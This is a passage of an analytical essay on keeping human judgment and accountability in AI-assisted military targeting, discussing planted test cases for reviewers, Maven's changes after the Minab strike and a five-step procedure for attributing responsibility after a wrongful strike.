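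Supervisors can also plant test cases in which they know the recommendation is wrong. Airport security services similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Suppose a targeting system makes one mistake in 500 cases and a reviewer handles 50 cases a day. The reviewer will see a real mistake about once every ten working days. Two planted cases a day would provide 20 tests in that time and add 4 per cent to the workload. These tests would distinguish a careful reviewer who agrees with an excellent system from a careless one who approves everything, which approval rates and entropy scores cannot do.

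The evidence for planting errors in targeting is indirect. People make more automation-bias errors with systems that are consistently accurate, so occasional mistakes may keep them alert. But a reviewer who expects tests may dismiss a real anomaly as another test. Nobody should plant a false target in a system connected to a live weapon, so the base-defence team would have to plant errors in a simulator.

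Limits on cases per hour address both hurried approval and schedules that leave the commander no time to refuse. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that operators have very little time to review targets and that mistakes will follow. Long shifts are a related problem. Devitt recalls that British naval radar operators missed more signals the longer their watches lasted, an effect researchers have studied since the Second World War.

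Limiting how fast people review targets requires much more staff time. At 20 seconds each, one person could review 1,000 targets in under six hours. At five minutes each, the same list would take about 83 hours, or slightly more than ten eight-hour shifts. Reviewers could also easily evade a limit on average time by spending an hour on one target and a second on each of the rest, so supervisors would need to know which files reviewers opened. None of this helps a team facing a single aircraft, because the team does not control when the aircraft arrives.

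### Letting people refuse

The leader in version 3 needed permission to hold fire, which a better display would not have provided. The commander could change the order to let leaders hold fire when they cannot reach a superior. A unit could also require the same paperwork for approving a recommendation as for rejecting one, and review a sample of both. People would still answer for careless refusals, but they would not be punished simply for refusing.

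Research on mock jurors suggests that rejecting a machine's advice can bring extra blame. We don't know how much this affects soldiers, because the experiments on following and rejecting advice let participants refuse freely. Removing the penalty for refusing could lead more operators to wrongly refuse to fire. Commanders should weigh this risk before changing the order, which they may have written because leaders at remote posts had hesitated during real attacks.

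### When human intervention makes results worse

All these measures assume that people with enough information, time and freedom will improve on the machine's results, but people sometimes make them worse. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, mostly students in Switzerland, to predict how well American school students had done in a maths test. Participants received a recommendation from a statistical model or another person. Some had to submit it unchanged, and others could adjust it.

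The adjustments made the predictions less accurate. Participants were also less likely to adjust the recommendations with the largest errors, and when they did, they made smaller changes. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* cites a similar finding, that people working with AI often do worse than the AI alone.

This is a strong objection to asking people to fine-tune a machine's output, but a weaker one to giving them separate evidence. The participants saw the same nine facts about each student that the model used, and they got no feedback on their accuracy during the task. Like the leader in version 2, they had little basis for recognising a particular mistake. The result might have been different if they could have phoned the student's teacher.

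Whether the machine is better also depends on where and when people use it. Air Force Times reports that Maven's accuracy in the Pentagon's 2024 data was about 60 per cent overall but below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. Current versions may do much better, but a single average would hide such a difference between conditions in any version. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) analyses early military AI in Somalia and reports no evidence that it reduced civilian harm.

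A human reviewer may be worth having even if review increases the total number of mistakes. Suppose 98 of 100 recommended strikes are right, and a reviewer stops one of the two wrong strikes but also refuses three of the right ones. Mistakes rise from two to four, but the review is still worthwhile if a wrongful strike is more than three times as bad as a missed valid one. The case for human intervention is much stronger in planned strikes than in emergencies, because mistakenly refusing to strike a fixed target often only causes a delay, while a mistaken refusal when a base is under attack may lead to deaths.

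### What Central Command changed after Minab

US Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. Central Command has also added more publicly available information and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

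These changes could well prevent another mistake like the one at Minab, where public sources identified the school. They will help more if the second check uses recent public information, which can reveal an outdated label, because checking the same military record again will probably repeat the error. Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself, so a person still has to act on its findings.

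A second machine check gives people something to judge if its warning reaches an officer with the time to investigate and the authority to remove the target, but it does not restore human judgment by itself. When the check finds nothing, officers might trust the target too readily, much as the West Point cadets deferred more to an adviser they believed was well tested. Someone also has to decide how large an inconsistency must be before Maven flags it, which gives investigators another threshold to examine.

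Meanwhile, fewer people are available to respond. Central Command's ten-person civilian-harm team has shrunk to one, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). In an Army exercise, an AI assistant reportedly cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97 per cent, the equivalent of cutting ten hours to 18 minutes. That figure measures speed, not accuracy. The assistant could improve human judgment if staff spent the time saved on doubtful cases, but not if commanders used it to justify leaving one person to do the work of ten.

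Some other uses of AI would give people new information shortly before a strike. According to Devitt, the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation, reviewed more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm and proposed software that warns of civilians entering the target area, compares new images with an earlier estimate of the likely damage, detects when a team may be tracking the wrong vehicle, and recognises protected symbols. Larry Lewis, who led this work, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

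### Attributing a past decision

Good design reduces mistakes but does not eliminate them. After a harmful decision, an investigator can follow five steps to work out who was responsible for what.

1. Recover what the display showed, second by second, and what data had reached the system.
2. List the options that existed, including any that the display left out, and note whether each was possible, shown and acceptable.
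3. Find out what closed each of the other options, and who set that condition.
4. Ask what the operator could have known and done in the time available.
5. Make separate causal, moral and legal findings.

Investigators should recover the recordings before relying on anyone's memory. The crew of the USS Vincennes remembered an aircraft descending, but the ship's data showed that it was climbing.

The third step keeps an inquiry from stopping at the person nearest the weapon. Devitt cites an account of the attack on the hospital in Kunduz, after which the US military punished 12 of the 16 people involved. But Doctors Without Borders never received an answer when it asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible. Inquiries also have a legal reason to examine earlier decisions, because, as Völkerrechtsblog argues, the duty to verify a target applies throughout the targeting process,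 including the stages that use AI.

### Asking the operator

Logs show what an operator did but not whether the operator felt free to do anything else. Devitt has proposed interview questions, or probes, that could help with the fourth step. They extend the critical decision method, in which a researcher takes someone point by point through a past decision.

Devitt starts from three conditions for moral responsibility: freedom to decide, awareness of the situation, and the ability to act as one intends. Researchers already have tests of situational awareness. The new probes cover agency and capability, and also the feeling of responsibility.

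| Group | What the interviewer asks | What the answer might reveal in the base-defence case |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | When did you feel free to apply your own considerations, and when precisely did that stop? | An order or a threat of punishment |
| Capability | When did you feel capable of deciding, given your skills, knowledge and abilities? | Poor training, or a display that the leader could not question |
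| Responsibility | When did you feel responsible, and how did you determine which person or system was? | A habit of treating the system's verdict as final |

In each group, the interviewer also asks which features of the process affected the feeling. For a designer, "The word 'unacceptable' appeared in red" would be a more useful answer than "I felt pressured".

Devitt presents the probes as a proposal and calls for more research. They are meant partly for studying teams before deployment, when a bad answer can still lead to a better display. Answers given after a death are harder to interpret, because a leader who faces punishment has a reason to report feeling powerless, and one who feels terrible guilt may claim more control than they had. The answers are therefore most useful as leads. If a leader reports no longer feeling free after a call from a superior, investigators know which recording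 to find.

### Version 2, step by step

Suppose investigators apply the five steps to version 2 and have every record they need.

The screen recording shows "warn" and "hold" marked unacceptable. It shows no flight plan and no sign that the software had left anything out. The leader approved the shot after 15 seconds. A separate log shows that the plan had reached the system 40 minutes earlier and that the filter had kept it off the display.

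All three options were possible, in the sense that the leader could approve "engage" or prevent the shot by not approving it. Only "engage" was acceptable given what the display showed, although "hold" and "warn" were at least defensible given all the information in the system. The leader did not have a fourth option, searching for flight plans, because the display had no menu for it.

"Warn" failed because the alert came too late for the pilot to answer, so investigators need to know who set the rule for raising an alert. "Hold" looked unacceptable because the leader had no evidence that the aircraft was civilian. The settings history shows which engineer wrote the filter, which officer accepted it and who tested it.

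Even if the filter was a fault, it might not have affected the outcome. To find out, investigators show the scene, with the flight plan on the display, to 20 other trained leaders who do not know what happened. The filter probably affected the outcome if 16 hold fire, and probably did not if nearly all still fire. Investigators should also check whether the software used the plan in its assessment. If it did and still marked "hold" unacceptable, they need to examine the assessment as well as the filter.

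The leader could not have found the plan in 20 seconds. The manual did not mention the filter, and the base had no outside line to air traffic control. In the interview, the leader reports having had no way to question the display, and the logs support this. The leader also reports feeling free and fully responsible throughout, but that feeling does not make the leader blameworthy.

If 16 of the 20 other leaders held fire, the findings would look like this.

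| | Causal | Moral | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | The shot depended on the approval | Not to blame, because of ignorance | Honest mistake, so no crime |
| People who wrote, accepted and tested the filter | The filter probably changed the decision | To blame if they knew or should have known what it hid | Discipline possible if they were careless |
| Armed force | It supplied the system and the training | Answerable for any failure to test the display properly | The state is probably responsible if showing the plan was feasible |

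The separate columns keep investigators from treating one finding as a substitute for another. For example, if everyone took reasonable care with the filter, investigators may find a clear cause and a duty to compensate the family, but no one to punish.

### Findings that would change the result

One new piece of evidence could turn this case into any of the others.

If the log had the wrong time and the flight plan arrived only after the shot, the result would be the same as in version 1. Nobody would have had evidence that the aircraft was civilian, so the filter would have hidden nothing that mattered. Investigators would first have to confirm that no other part of the armed force had the plan. If another office had the plan but no link to the base, the case would still resemble version 2, as the 2019 note about Minab does.

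A voice recording could lead to the same result as version 3. Suppose the leader has heard about the plan from a colleague. An unwritten local order requires consent to hold fire, so the leader asks for it, but no superior answers. The leader therefore knows what the display did not show. The inquiry would shift mostly to whoever gave the order, but the leader would still have to explain why obeying it mattered more than the evidence about the pilot.

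If the screen recording turned out to come from another console, and the leader's own screen had shown the plan all along, the result would be the same as in version 4, because the leader could have read the plan and was free to hold. Investigators would still need to ask what the leader was doing during those 15 seconds, since dealing with a second aircraft is a better explanation than not paying attention.

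### The records an inquiry needs

Without these records, investigators might be unable to tell the four versions apart. A team therefore needs to keep:

- a timed recording of each operator's screen
- a log of incoming data, with its age, its origin and anything the filter removed
- a history of software versions, thresholds and filters that identifies who changed and approved them
- written orders and recordings of spoken ones
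- the operator's first judgment, the files the operator opened, and the time of approval
- results from training and planted test cases
- an assessment of the outcome that does not depend on the same system.

All these records take up storage and would be valuable to an enemy. Operators who know that someone may examine every click could also start acting to protect themselves. But if a force keeps only the approvals, it will have good evidence against its operators and very little about anyone else.

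The last item on the list is especially at risk in the United States. The Pentagon was developing a data platform for tracking civilian harm, due to enter initial use on 1 October 2025. The Department of War Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the department had stopped funding the platform. In May 2026, Admiral Cooper said he knew of only one active civilian-casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions used against Iran, according to The Intercept, while the monitoring group Airwars has documented hundreds of incidents. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries that do not assess the effects of operations involving AI cannot say whether their tools are making things better or worse.

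As of 26 November 2026, the Pentagon had not released its findings on Minab. The public therefore does not know what was on the screen of the officer who approved the strike, and cannot complete even the first step of the procedure. It is also unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip that check on the first day of a campaign.
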